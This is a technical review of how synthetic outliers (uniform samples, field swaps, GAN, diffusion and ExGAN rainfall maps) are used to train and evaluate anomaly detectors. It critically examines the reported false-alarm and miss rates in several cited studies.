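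The cutoff m/n depends on how many outliers the engineer generates. Unless the training reweights the two groups, doubling that number doubles the density an observation needs to be accepted, and so raises the false alarm rate. Steinbuss and Böhm find it surprising that many inventors of these methods don't discuss this.

If real anomalies follow the same distribution as the artificial ones, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other region with the same false alarm rate misses fewer anomalies than the level set. The share of artificial outliers accepted is then also an estimate of the miss rate. Neither is guaranteed if real anomalies follow a different distribution.

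Whether outliers are uniform depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the logarithm of a healthy reading follows N(0,1), so that typical readings are around 1. If the outliers are uniform on the logarithmic scale, the best range to accept as healthy, at a 5% false alarm rate, is 0.14 to 7.1. If they are uniform on the original scale, it is 0.026 to 5.2. A reading of 0.05 raises an alarm only in the first case, and a reading of 6 only in the second. Both scales are reasonable, and we can't tell from normal data which one suits the failures.

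### The cost of dimension

Uniform outliers also become impractical when each observation contains many measurements. Suppose the normal data fill a ball, and the engineer scatters outliers in the smallest cube that contains it. For an even number of dimensions d, the ball fills this share of the cube:

π^(d/2) / (2^d × (d/2)!)

The share of outliers that land in the ball is 79% in two dimensions, 0.25% in 10, and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in 20. Out of 100,000 outliers, about 250 would land in the ball in 10 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the engineer would need about 41 million to expect one. The rest fall in the corners of the cube, where almost any detector rejects them.

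Tax and Duin reduced this problem by scattering outliers in a sphere around the normal data. On the first texture image, with 12 measurements per patch, the detector tuned with outliers from a box accepted 0.01% of those outliers but 51% of the real ones. The detector tuned with outliers from a sphere accepted 5.0% and 15.6%, respectively. The box gave worse results because nearly all its outliers could be rejected without a tight boundary around the normal data.

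Using a sphere only delays the problem until the number of dimensions grows. With 160 measurements per patch, the detector accepted practically none of the artificial outliers but 42% of the real ones. In 160 dimensions, a ball with a radius only 10% shorter than that of the outer sphere has about a twenty-millionth of its volume, so a loose boundary can look perfect because it rejects nearly all the artificial outliers. For the 1,800 numbers in each window of the Z24 bridge data, a radius just 1% shorter would have a similar effect.

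Engineers can compress the data first, but they may discard the measurements that would reveal a failure. Tax and Duin found little loss on the first image when they reduced the data to as few as about 10 measurements, but they needed real outliers to check this.

### Other ways to make outliers

Steinbuss and Böhm describe many alternatives, most of which keep the outliers closer to the normal data. Each works best for a different kind of failure:

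| Method | How it makes an outlier | Failures it might resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Local spheres | Picks a random point in a small sphere around a normal observation | Small departures in any direction |
| Added noise | Adds random noise to a normal observation | Small errors in many measurements |
| Boundary shifting | Finds normal observations at the edge of the data and uses them to push observations outwards | Conditions just beyond the usual range |
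| Tail sampling | Draws every measurement from more than three standard deviations off its average | Extreme readings everywhere at once |
| Marginal sampling | Draws each measurement independently from its normal values | Broken relationships between measurements |
| Value replacement | Replaces one measurement with another value from the data | A single wrong sensor or field |

Boundary shifting has the same aim as generating boundary samples with a GAN, but uses geometry instead of a trained network. Marginal sampling can make outliers that no limit on a single sensor would catch, such as a turbine producing full power in light wind. However, if the measurements are unrelated, the samples have the same distribution as the normal data, so they aren't outliers.

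Steinbuss and Böhm describe a trade-off in choosing among these methods. Spreading outliers over the whole space requires few assumptions about failures, but most of those outliers are too easy to reject. Outliers close to the normal data are more informative for a detector, but only if failures also occur there. In their experiments, outliers similar to the normal data generally worked well, though the quality of each method varied widely between datasets. Results differed somewhat between training a classifier with the outliers and tuning a one-class detector with them, but neither was clearly better.

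Researchers also use artificial failures to compare detectors. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) tested 14 detectors on simulated healthy data in three clusters and simulated faults spread over a sphere. With fewer than 20 fault examples, detectors that ignored the labels did best. Those that learned from labelled faults improved greatly at around 30 to 50 examples. Because the researchers had defined both distributions, they could compare every detector with an ideal one, which nobody can do for a real machine. But these counts may well differ for faults that are distributed differently.

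### Do the outliers need to resemble failures?

Lau and colleagues built on density level sets by adding uniform synthetic anomalies to training data that also included one known kind of real anomaly, or several kinds for harmful text. They tested the detectors mostly on kinds absent from the training data. For a plain neural-network classifier, the synthetic anomalies improved the area under the precision-recall curve for 19 of 24 unknown kinds.

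On a network-intrusion dataset, the classifier scored 0.35 on unfamiliar denial-of-service attacks without synthetic anomalies, worse than the 0.43 expected from guessing. Adding one synthetic anomaly per thousand real records raised the score to 0.74, and adding as many as there were real records raised it to 0.79. With 20 times as many synthetic anomalies as real records, it fell to 0.76, and the score for a known kind of attack was 0.30, down from 0.61 without any. One per thousand is only about 70 points in a 119-dimensional space, so they can't have covered much of it. They probably helped by stopping the classifier from treating everything unlike the known attack as normal.

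The detectors nevertheless did worse on unknown anomalies than on synthetic ones. Validation scores, which covered normal data, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies, were usually perfect, but scores on unknown anomalies could be low, especially for harmful text. Lau and colleagues reply that their synthetic anomalies are meant to label the empty parts of the space as anomalous, so that the detector rejects any data that falls there. They aren't meant to resemble unknown anomalies. If anyone knew what those looked like, they could train an ordinary classifier on them.

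This is a good argument for training on synthetic anomalies, and the improved results support it. It doesn't justify using the anomalies to estimate the miss rate, so an engineer who trains on uniform outliers should still set the threshold on separate normal data.

### Swapped fields in a mobile network

A more realistic kind of synthetic anomaly combines parts of real records. In *Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus*, Garg and Amaral Cejas (2026) looked for contradictions between SS7, Diameter and GTP, three protocols that mobile networks use to manage subscribers and their connections. A message in one protocol might place a phone in France while a message in another places it in Japan. Each message looks valid alone, so a monitor that checks one protocol at a time would miss the contradiction.

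The researchers combined each subscriber's messages from one minute into a single record, and kept the 8,122 records that covered at least two protocols. They made synthetic anomalies by swapping one group of fields, such as the location or the session number, between two records. There were 13 groups of fields and each swap altered two records, so they report 8,122 × 13 × 2 = 211,172 swapped records.

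Six language models then turned the text of each record into a list of numbers. For each model, an isolation forest, which detects points that are easy to separate from the rest, flagged the records it classified as anomalous. A record's anomaly score is the number of forests that flagged it, from zero to six. The table shows how the results change as the score required for an alarm rises.

| Votes required | Records flagged | Originals among them | Share of originals flagged | Share of swapped records missed |
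|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,819 | 12 | 0.15% | 54% |
| 2 | 55,411 | 7 | 0.09% | 74% |
| 3 | 30,131 | 4 | 0.05% | 86% |
| 4 | 16,996 | 3 | 0.04% | 92% |
| 5 | 8,468 | 0 | 0% | 96% |
| 6 | 2,120 | 0 | 0% | 99% |

The detectors flagged 46% of swapped records and 0.15% of originals, a difference so large that they clearly respond to something in the swapped records. These rates are more informative than the count of 12 originals among 96,819 flagged records, because swapped records make up 96% of the collection, so even random alarms would consist mostly of them. It is unclear whether the detectors respond to the contradictions or to other traces of the swapping.

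There are several reasons for doubt. The researchers labeled the swapped records with the type of swap, and their description of how they prepared the text doesn't mention removing the labels. If the labels stayed in, the detectors may have been reacting to them. The swapped collection also seems to contain a larger share of short records. Two of the language models could read only short records, and they could process about 26% of the swapped records but only 12% of the originals. Swapping a field shouldn't change a record's length much, so the swaps themselves probably don't explain the difference.

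The number of swapped records also seems too high. It equals the full 26 altered records for every original, although Garg and Amaral Cejas say they skipped pairs in which a field was absent. Because 4,680 of the original records lack one of the three protocols entirely, some of those swaps should have been impossible.

The training data also favored detecting the swapped records, because each isolation forest trained on the original records plus swapped ones equal to 5% of the originals, with examples of every type of swap. The researchers kept separate swapped records for testing but seem to have tested on the same originals used in training. The 0.15% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate on future traffic.

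The 54% miss rate is also hard to interpret. The researchers set each isolation forest to flag 1% of its training data. With five swapped records for every 100 originals, each forest could flag only about one record in 105, or at most 21% of the swapped records in its training data, however well it separated them. The four models that could process every record each flagged about 17% of all swapped records, close to that limit. A looser cutoff might have caught many more, but how many false alarms it would have added is unknown.

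A control experiment could help show what the detectors respond to. The researchers could change a subscriber's location consistently in all three protocols, which would alter the record without creating a contradiction. If the detectors flagged these records as often as the swapped ones, they would be responding to the editing. Garg and Amaral Cejas caution that their results are not a calibration against real security incidents, and they suggest testing the scores on real cases once analysts have labelled some.

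### Anomalies designed to evade detection

Lau and colleagues describe anomalies crafted to evade detection as the extreme case in which good results on synthetic anomalies don't carry over to real ones. A network attacker can adapt to the detector in this way, but a physical fault such as a crack in a bridge does not.

An attacker who can test records against the detector, or against a copy of it, can keep changing a record until the detector accepts it. If the accepted region fills only a millionth of the space, a million uniform outliers might produce a single miss. But the attacker needs only one accepted record that still does what they want, and can then reuse it. The miss rate against that attacker could be close to 100%. The detector may still be useful, because some attacks won't work if they have to look normal.

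Engineers can generate outliers that a detector wrongly accepts and train the detector on them. Steinbuss and Böhm note that such outliers can be very useful, but that methods for finding them tend to be specific to one classifier or task. A low miss rate on these examples would measure performance against only one simulated attacker, and a real attacker might use a different method.

Random swaps model this kind of opponent poorly. In the mobile network, someone who forged a location in one protocol could also forge it in the other two, which would remove the contradiction. Garg and Amaral Cejas acknowledge that real attacks might involve several coordinated changes or unfold over longer periods. Their records can't represent either case because each covers one minute and contains a single swap.

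## Image classifiers: GAN-made outliers compared with real ones

Outliers made of random pixel values work poorly for photographs because they look like noise, and a network can learn to reject noise without learning to reject a photograph of something unfamiliar. Researchers have instead tried GAN-generated images and real photographs of unrelated things, which are more realistic.

The detectors in this work are image classifiers. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, even for an image that shows none of the ten. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) cites a classifier of handwritten digits that often gave its answer a probability of 91% when the image was random noise. The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the highest of the probabilities. It works only if the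 highest probability is lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and including outliers in the training data is meant to produce that difference.

### The 95% operating point

Many of these studies report the share of outliers that score above the 95th percentile of normal images' scores. At this threshold, the false alarm rate is 5%.

That calculation uses no outliers, real or synthetic. Outliers can only change the detector, when engineers retrain the network on them or use them to choose its settings. In the running example, where normal scores follow N(0,1) and failures N(3,1), a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.64, and the detector misses 8.8% of failures. If training on synthetic outliers moves the failures' scores to N(4,1) and leaves the normal scores unchanged, the threshold stays at 1.64 and the miss rate falls to 0.9%. Retraining usually shifts the normal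 scores too, so the engineer has to recompute the percentile.

A false alarm rate of 5% is high for most monitoring. A factory that photographs 10,000 good parts a day would get 500 false alarms a day. A detector that does well at 5% may also do badly at the 0.135% rate used for the bridges.

Some papers use a similar name for the reverse measure, the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Finding that threshold requires anomalies. The two measures agree in the running example, at 8.8%, but only because both groups of scores have the same spread. If the failures' scores had a standard deviation of 2, the detector would miss 25% of failures at the threshold set on normal data, and catching 95% of them would raise the false alarm rate to 61%.

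### Training a classifier and a GAN together

Lee and colleagues start with a training loss for the classifier that they call the confidence loss:

E_normal[ −log P(y | x) ] + β × E_outlier[ KL( U ‖ P(· | x) ) ]

The first term is the usual one, which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct class y of a normal image x. The second applies to outliers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and U gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the second term is zero if the classifier gives each class 10%, and 1.85 if it gives one class 91% and the other nine 1% each. The weight β sets how much the second term counts.

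Training with this loss requires outliers, and nobody can sample every kind. Lee and colleagues argue for using outliers close to the normal data, and illustrate this with a two-dimensional example with two classes. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident in the space around the two classes. When they scattered 100 over a square 40 units wide, it was unsure everywhere except where there were normal data, even outside that square. They concede that enough outliers in the large square would probably have the same effect, but that the number needed for images might be almost infinite.

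They therefore train a GAN to make outliers near the normal data. The generator tries to minimize, and the discriminator to maximize:

β × E_generated[ KL( U ‖ P(· | x) ) ] + E_normal[ log D(x) ] + E_generated[ log(1 − D(x)) ]

The last two terms are the ordinary GAN objective, which keeps the samples close to the normal data by penalizing the generator for samples that the discriminator can easily tell from real ones. The first term penalizes it for samples that the classifier classifies with high confidence, which are mostly those in the middle of a class. Together, the terms push the samples to the edge of the normal data, so these are boundary samples, like those of Fence GAN. In a two-dimensional test, the samples settled around the edge, while an ordinary GAN's samples covered the middle.

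The first term uses the classifier's confidence to estimate how common an image is, which can be misleading. A classifier may be unsure about an image because it lies between two classes, so the generator can also satisfy the term by blending a cat with a dog. If the classifier is overconfident outside the normal data, as most are before this training, the term pushes the generator away from regions where outliers are needed.

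In each round of training, Lee and colleagues update the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, which learns to be unsure about the generator's newest samples. They write that this process is guaranteed to converge because every step lowers the objective. That can't be right as stated, since the discriminator's steps raise the objective, and GANs often fail to settle at an equilibrium.

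The experiments used two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographed digits from house numbers). For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained each classifier using the other collection as real outliers. The table shows the share of outliers detected when the classifier accepts 95% of normal images. TinyImageNet contains photographs of many kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes.

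| Normal data | Outliers in the test | No outliers in training | Real outliers | GAN samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% (same collection) | 90.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% (same collection) | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

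Training with GAN samples improved detection in every row of the table and hardly changed classification accuracy. For the classifier trained on house numbers, real photographs worked slightly better than GAN samples as outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, training with real house numbers taught it to reject house numbers but little else, and GAN samples worked clearly better on the other two collections. Even with GAN samples, the detector missed about 60% of the unfamiliar scenes while rejecting one normal image in 20.

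Lee and colleagues used outliers to choose their settings, though they call it remarkable that the GAN version beats real outliers while training only on normal data. For each collection of test outliers, they set aside 1,000 images and used them to pick β, the learning rate and the batch size from 126 possible combinations. They also reported the best test result for each method. An engineer with no outliers couldn't do any of this. If 1,000 outliers of the right kind were available, the engineer could train on them directly.

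### Unrelated photographs as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real outliers from a much broader source. For classifiers of CIFAR images and house numbers, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. Their penalty on outliers is the same as Lee and colleagues', apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. They fixed the penalty's weight early on using separate validation outliers, then tested on kinds of outlier they hadn't used for training or tuning.

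The main measure is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. The method, called outlier exposure, reduced this rate from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

They also tested GAN samples directly. They trained new classifiers using Lee and colleagues' published code and default settings. They used one classifier for all the test outliers instead of tuning a new one for each. They then trained the GAN-trained classifier further on the real photographs.

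| Normal data | Measure | No outliers | GAN samples | GAN samples, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False alarm rate with 95% of anomalies caught | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarm rate with 95% of anomalies caught | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

Without tuning on the test outliers, most of the GAN's benefit disappeared. On CIFAR-10 the GAN samples improved the AUROC slightly but made the false alarm rate worse, so an engineer who looked only at the AUROC would have misjudged this threshold. The last column combines both kinds of outlier, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the real ones. The real outliers probably account for nearly all of the gain, because they did about as well alone in the main experiment, though with a differently trained network. The default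 settings may also have suited the GAN poorly, but finding better ones would again take outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues left larger images and text out of this comparison because the GAN could not generate them reliably.

These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found GAN samples better than real outliers on CIFAR-10. The likely explanation is that pictures from the web are much more varied than house numbers. In a further test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with 30, and adding more classes beyond that barely helped. The number of images mattered much less, and 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as the full collection.

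Lee and colleagues designed their GAN to generate samples close to the normal data, but this closeness had mixed effects. In experiments with text, outliers that were obviously different from the normal data let the network learn a trivial cue, and making them more similar helped a lot. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest to reject, the detector got better at rejecting the hardest anomalies and slightly worse at rejecting plain noise. A set of boundary samples may have the same weakness.

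Real outliers have limits too. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector trained on outliers from another dataset tends to learn differences between the datasets, such as how the pictures look, instead of what they show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits, and reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects photographed under changed conditions. That loss could be a serious drawback in a factory, where the lighting will change far more often than an unrelated animal will appear on camera.

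### OpenGAN: choosing the checkpoint

A GAN's discriminator can also serve as the detector, although in theory perfect training makes it useless. Kong and Ramanan (2021) found in *OpenGAN* that it can work very well if training stops at the right moment.

Their objective adds real outliers to the ordinary GAN game:

E_normal[ log D(x) ] + λ₁ × E_outlier[ log(1 − D(x)) ] + λ₂ × E_generated[ log(1 − D(x)) ]

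The discriminator maximizes this and the generator minimizes it. If λ₁ is zero, training uses no real outliers and the method is an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0. In the best versions, an existing classifier first turns each image into a list of a few hundred numbers, called features, and the GAN learns to imitate those rather than the pixels.

During training, the program saves a copy of the discriminator, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data. Kong and Ramanan tried using the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. The best detectors came from intermediate checkpoints, which they selected using a validation set of real outliers. How well a checkpoint distinguished generated samples from real ones did not correlate with how well it detected real outliers. They concluded that synthetic data are "insufficient to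 be used for model selection", though they tested only the GAN's own samples, which its discriminator had trained on, and not synthetic anomalies made another way.

With its checkpoint chosen using outliers, OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10, with six classes as normal data and the other four as outliers. The outliers used to choose the checkpoint apparently came from the same four classes as the test outliers, which makes the result too optimistic for outliers of an unknown kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for outlier detectors, lists *OpenGAN* among the papers that chose settings on test samples.

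A second, more informative experiment used TinyImageNet photographs as normal data and took outliers from four other collections: CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits and street scenes. Kong and Ramanan used each collection in turn as the known outliers and tested on all four. In a third experiment, the detector had to find unfamiliar objects, such as strollers, within street scenes, and the known outliers came from the same kind of scene as the test ones. The table gives the AUROC, excluding cases in the second experiment where known and test outliers came from the same collection.

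| Detector | Outliers in training | Photographs | Objects in street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | None | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| OpenGAN-0 | GAN samples | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| Two-way classifier | Real outliers | 0.893 | 0.861 |
| OpenGAN | GAN samples and real outliers | 0.980 | 0.885 |

On photographs, training on GAN samples worked better than training on real outliers from a single unrelated collection, and adding those real outliers to the GAN samples did not help. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. In street scenes, where the real outliers resembled the test outliers, the real outliers worked much better than GAN samples. OpenGAN-0 did slightly worse there than the plain classifier's highest probability, which needs no GAN.

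OpenGAN-0 never trained on real outliers, but each of its results depends on a checkpoint chosen with them. In the tests on photographs, the outliers used for this choice didn't have to resemble the ones the detector met later. With house numbers as the validation set, the AUROC was 0.946 on street scenes. Choosing a checkpoint this way was less reliable when the GAN worked on pixels. A checkpoint chosen with CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.550 on handwritten digits, hardly better than guessing. Kong and Ramanan warn that a validation set with an unknown bias could ruin the detector.

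An engineer with no outliers would have about 50 saved discriminators and no evidence about which of them work. The engineer could use normal data to set a 5% false alarm rate for each one, but a useless discriminator can meet that target too. ALGAN, the detector that makes pseudo-anomalies from unusual latent variables, depended on real defects in the same way.

The threshold itself is a smaller problem. Kong and Ramanan found that rejecting anything the discriminator scores below 0.5 doesn't work, because the scores look like probabilities but are poorly calibrated. They note that the AUROC doesn't reveal this. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-back normal images would avoid the problem.

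The OpenOOD benchmark now requires validation outliers whose classes don't overlap with those in the test, and uses them to choose checkpoints as well as settings. This tests detectors more fairly, but it still requires the user to have some outliers. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes calibrating the detector instead on normal images that the classifier gets wrong. Collecting these takes no extra work, but because they are still normal images, a detector that learns to flag confusing photographs of cats may still miss other objects that it confidently mistakes for cats.

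### Outliers from diffusion models

Most recent work on synthetic outliers for classifiers uses diffusion models. Dream-OOD (2023), described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), learns a feature space tied to the names of the normal classes. It picks points where normal images are rare, and a diffusion model turns them into pictures. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the normal features closest to the boundary between classes and pushes them across it.

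Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, steer the diffusion model as it removes noise. Each step nudges the picture so that an existing classifier recognizes it less, or so that its features move further from those of normal images. Small nudges give pictures that are hard to tell from normal ones, and large nudges give pictures that are too easy to reject, so Gao and colleagues mix 25 combinations of step sizes. *ARES* (2025) argues for leaving the neighborhood of the normal data altogether.

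The table shows Gao and colleagues' results on ImageNet-100, a collection of larger photographs in 100 classes. The middle column gives the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, averaged over four collections of outliers. NCIS is another diffusion method.

| Outliers in training | Miss rate | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (highest class probability) | 48.1% | 87.6% |
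| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 87.5% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 87.9% |
| NCIS | 33.9% | 87.2% |
| GOOD | 30.8% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, with a new anomaly score | 17.7% | 87.2% |

Diffusion models now clearly outperform the GAN, which did far worse here than using no outliers. That fits with Hendrycks and colleagues having difficulty generating larger images with a GAN.

Most of GOOD's lead over the earlier diffusion methods comes from its new score, which lowers the miss rate from 30.8% to 17.7%. The score combines the classifier's confidence with the distance to normal features, and weights them by how much the whole set of test images differs from normal data. No such set is available when a camera's images must be judged one at a time, so the fairer figure to compare with earlier methods is the 30.8% miss rate without the new score, which is about three points lower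 than NCIS's.

The methods' ranking also depends on the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues report miss rates of 19.5% for GOOD and 40.3% for Dream-OOD, but leave out BOOD. Liao and colleagues report that BOOD lowers Dream-OOD's 40.3% by 29.6 points, to about 10.7%, which would put it ahead of both.

None of this shows that generated outliers now work as well as real ones. Gao and colleagues write that GOOD outperforms earlier outlier-exposure methods, but their main tables don't include a classifier trained on real outliers. Comparing their figures with those of Hendrycks and colleagues would be misleading, because the networks and test images differ and the measure is reversed. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) says that real outliers "can achieve superior performance", depending on how they relate to the outliers that actually occur, and *Outlier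 Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls generating varied and representative outliers a key challenge.

In a direct comparison for *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), researchers trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with house numbers, CIFAR-10 images or generated near-normal images as outliers, and interpreted the results as support for the generated images. But both real collections are weak baselines, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that CIFAR-10 outliers hardly help a CIFAR-100 classifier. Comparing diffusion-made outliers with a broad collection of real photographs, using the same network and tests, would settle the question.

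Results are also mixed for object detectors, which locate things within a picture. In *Dream-Box* (2025), diffusion-made outliers did only about as well as earlier methods. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace some objects in street photographs with strange ones, and trained a detector to treat these as an extra class. The extra class also worked on real unfamiliar objects. Lee and colleagues had tried an extra class on CIFAR-10 with real house numbers as the outliers, and their detector caught 99.6% of house numbers but no unfamiliar objects or scenes. The variety and realism of the outliers probably explain the difference better than whether they were real.

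Diffusion-made outliers take much more computing. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) reports that Dream-OOD takes about 27 hours for CIFAR-100, including 10 hours to generate 100,000 images, compared with 2.4 hours for training on normal data alone. Diffusion-made outliers also depend on the huge collection of pictures that the diffusion model learned from. The engineer is in effect using real outliers that someone else collected, and no comparable collection exists for bridge vibrations.

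## Extreme rainfall: generating samples beyond the record

Flood engineers usually have many recorded storms, but few or none as large as the ones they must plan for. A common benchmark is the 100-year storm, a depth of rain that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. A seven-year record has about a 7% chance of including one. Estimates of that depth can jump when a very large storm is added to the record. The US weather agency NOAA raised its 100-year estimate for a day's rain around Houston by more than three inches when it updated its figures to include Hurricane Harvey (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*).

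A GAN called ExGAN generates rainfall samples at whatever rarity the user chooses. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, as peaks-over-threshold alarms do, to estimate how much rain a given rarity implies. Much of the uncertainty comes from that fit.

### The 1-in-1,000 day

Suppose a rain gauge has a record of 2,000 days. On 100 of them (5%), the rainfall exceeded 50 mm, by 10 mm on average. The peaks-over-threshold formula, which Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) review in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, uses these figures to estimate the rainfall that a day exceeds with a given probability. The average excess equals σ/(1 − γ), where σ is the scale and γ is the shape. If γ = 0.2, an average excess of 10 mm gives σ = 8 mm and σ/γ = 40 mm. A 1-in-1,000 day is 50 times rarer than a day above 50 mm, so its rainfall is 50 + 40 × (50^0.2 − 1), or about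 97 mm.

| Shape γ | Scale σ | 1-in-1,000 day | 100-year day (1 in 36,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12 mm | 83 mm | 97 mm |
| 0 | 10 mm | 89 mm | 125 mm |
| 0.2 | 8 mm | 97 mm | 190 mm |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.1, so we can't reliably distinguish these three shapes from the record. That doesn't matter much for the 1-in-1,000 day, because a 2,000-day record should contain about two days that wet. But the 100-year value lies far outside the record, and it nearly doubles from the first row to the last. If an engineer assumes γ = 0 and sets a flood alarm at 125 mm, but the real shape is 0.2, rainfall will pass that level about once every 11 years.

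### How ExGAN makes a rare storm

A tail fit gives an amount of rain but doesn't show where it falls. Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2021), in *ExGAN*, generate whole rainfall maps. The user supplies a measure of extremeness, R(x), which in their experiments is the total rainfall on map x, and a probability τ. The generated map x′ should be wet enough that a real day exceeds its total with probability τ:

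Prob( R(x) > R(x′) ) ≈ τ

There are too few extreme days to train a GAN on them alone, so ExGAN shifts the training set towards the extremes in steps. In each step it trains a GAN on the current set, keeps only the wettest of the remaining real maps, and replaces the rest with the wettest newly generated ones. Bhatia and colleagues used ten steps, each keeping the top 75%. Their training data cover 2010 to 2016, which is 2,557 days if none are missing. The first step would keep the wettest 1,917 real maps, generate 854 and add the wettest 640 of those. By the end, only 143 maps would be real. The other 2,414 would come from a GAN trained mostly on generated maps.

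If the generated maps are accurate, the final set represents the wettest 5.6% of days (0.75¹⁰), and a day that was rare in the original data is less rare in this set. After k steps that each keep a share c, its probability becomes:

τ′ = τ / cᵏ

A 1-in-1,000 day, for example, becomes a 1-in-56 day. ExGAN fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the rainfall totals in the shifted set and calculates the total that matches τ′:

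e′ = (σ/γ) × [ τ′^(−γ) − 1 ]

(A Pareto tail describes excesses over a starting level, so in principle that level has to be added back.)

The last component is a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a requested total e along with the latent variable z. It trains on the shifted set, with an extra loss term that penalizes maps with the wrong total:

average of | e − R(G(z, e)) | / e

To get a storm of probability τ, the user requests the total e′.

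The probability assigned to each storm is accurate only if all ten steps work as intended. If the maps generated at each step represented the top 80% of the previous set instead of the top 75%, the final set would represent the wettest 10.7% of days, ignoring the few real maps, and a storm labelled 1-in-1,000 would actually be about a 1-in-520 storm. Even after the shifting, the 100-year storm is still rare, at about 1 in 2,055 maps, so the set would contain only about one map that wet.

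### Tests on US rainfall

Bhatia and colleagues tested ExGAN on daily rainfall maps of the United States, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The test data run from January 2017 to August 2020 and include only days wetter than the 95th percentile of the training data. They compared ExGAN with an ordinary convolutional GAN that generates maps until one has total rainfall within 10% of the requested amount.

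| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary GAN | ExGAN | ExGAN without shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between real and generated features (FID) | 0.0406 | 0.0236 | 0.0493 |
| Error in reconstructing unseen extreme days | 0.0292 | 0.0172 | 0.0166 |
| Time for 100 maps at τ = 0.01 | 7.6 s | 0.002 s | not reported |
| Time for 100 maps at τ = 0.001 | none in an hour | 0.002 s | not reported |

ExGAN's maps missed the requested total by 3.1% on average. The shifting clearly improved realism as measured by FID, but it didn't help the generator reconstruct unseen extremes. Smaller steps also improved FID but made training longer.

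The ordinary GAN took about 0.08 seconds per accepted map at the 1-in-100 level. If its tail matched the fitted one, a 1-in-1,000 map should take roughly 0.8 seconds, but an hour of sampling produced none. Either the GAN almost never generates days that wet, or the fitted tail overestimates the rainfall at that level.

None of these measures shows whether a storm labelled 1-in-1,000 occurs that often. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that using the GAN means giving up theoretical guarantees, but they could have partly checked the labels against their own data. The test period has 1,339 days, so about 13 should exceed the 1-in-100 total. A count of 40 or of zero would have shown that the fit was wrong. The same check is nearly useless at 1-in-1,000, where the expected count is 1.3.

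The choice of R(x) also matters. A storm can flood one city on a day when the national total is ordinary, so a 1-in-100-year national total does not correspond to a 100-year flood on any particular river. A city would need to define R(x) as the rainfall over its own catchment.

### From generated storms to an alarm level

ExGAN generates maps of extreme rainfall but doesn't set alarm thresholds. If the alarm depends only on total rainfall, an engineer can take the threshold directly from the Pareto fit and doesn't need the GAN. The maps are useful when the anomaly score also depends on the pattern of rain.

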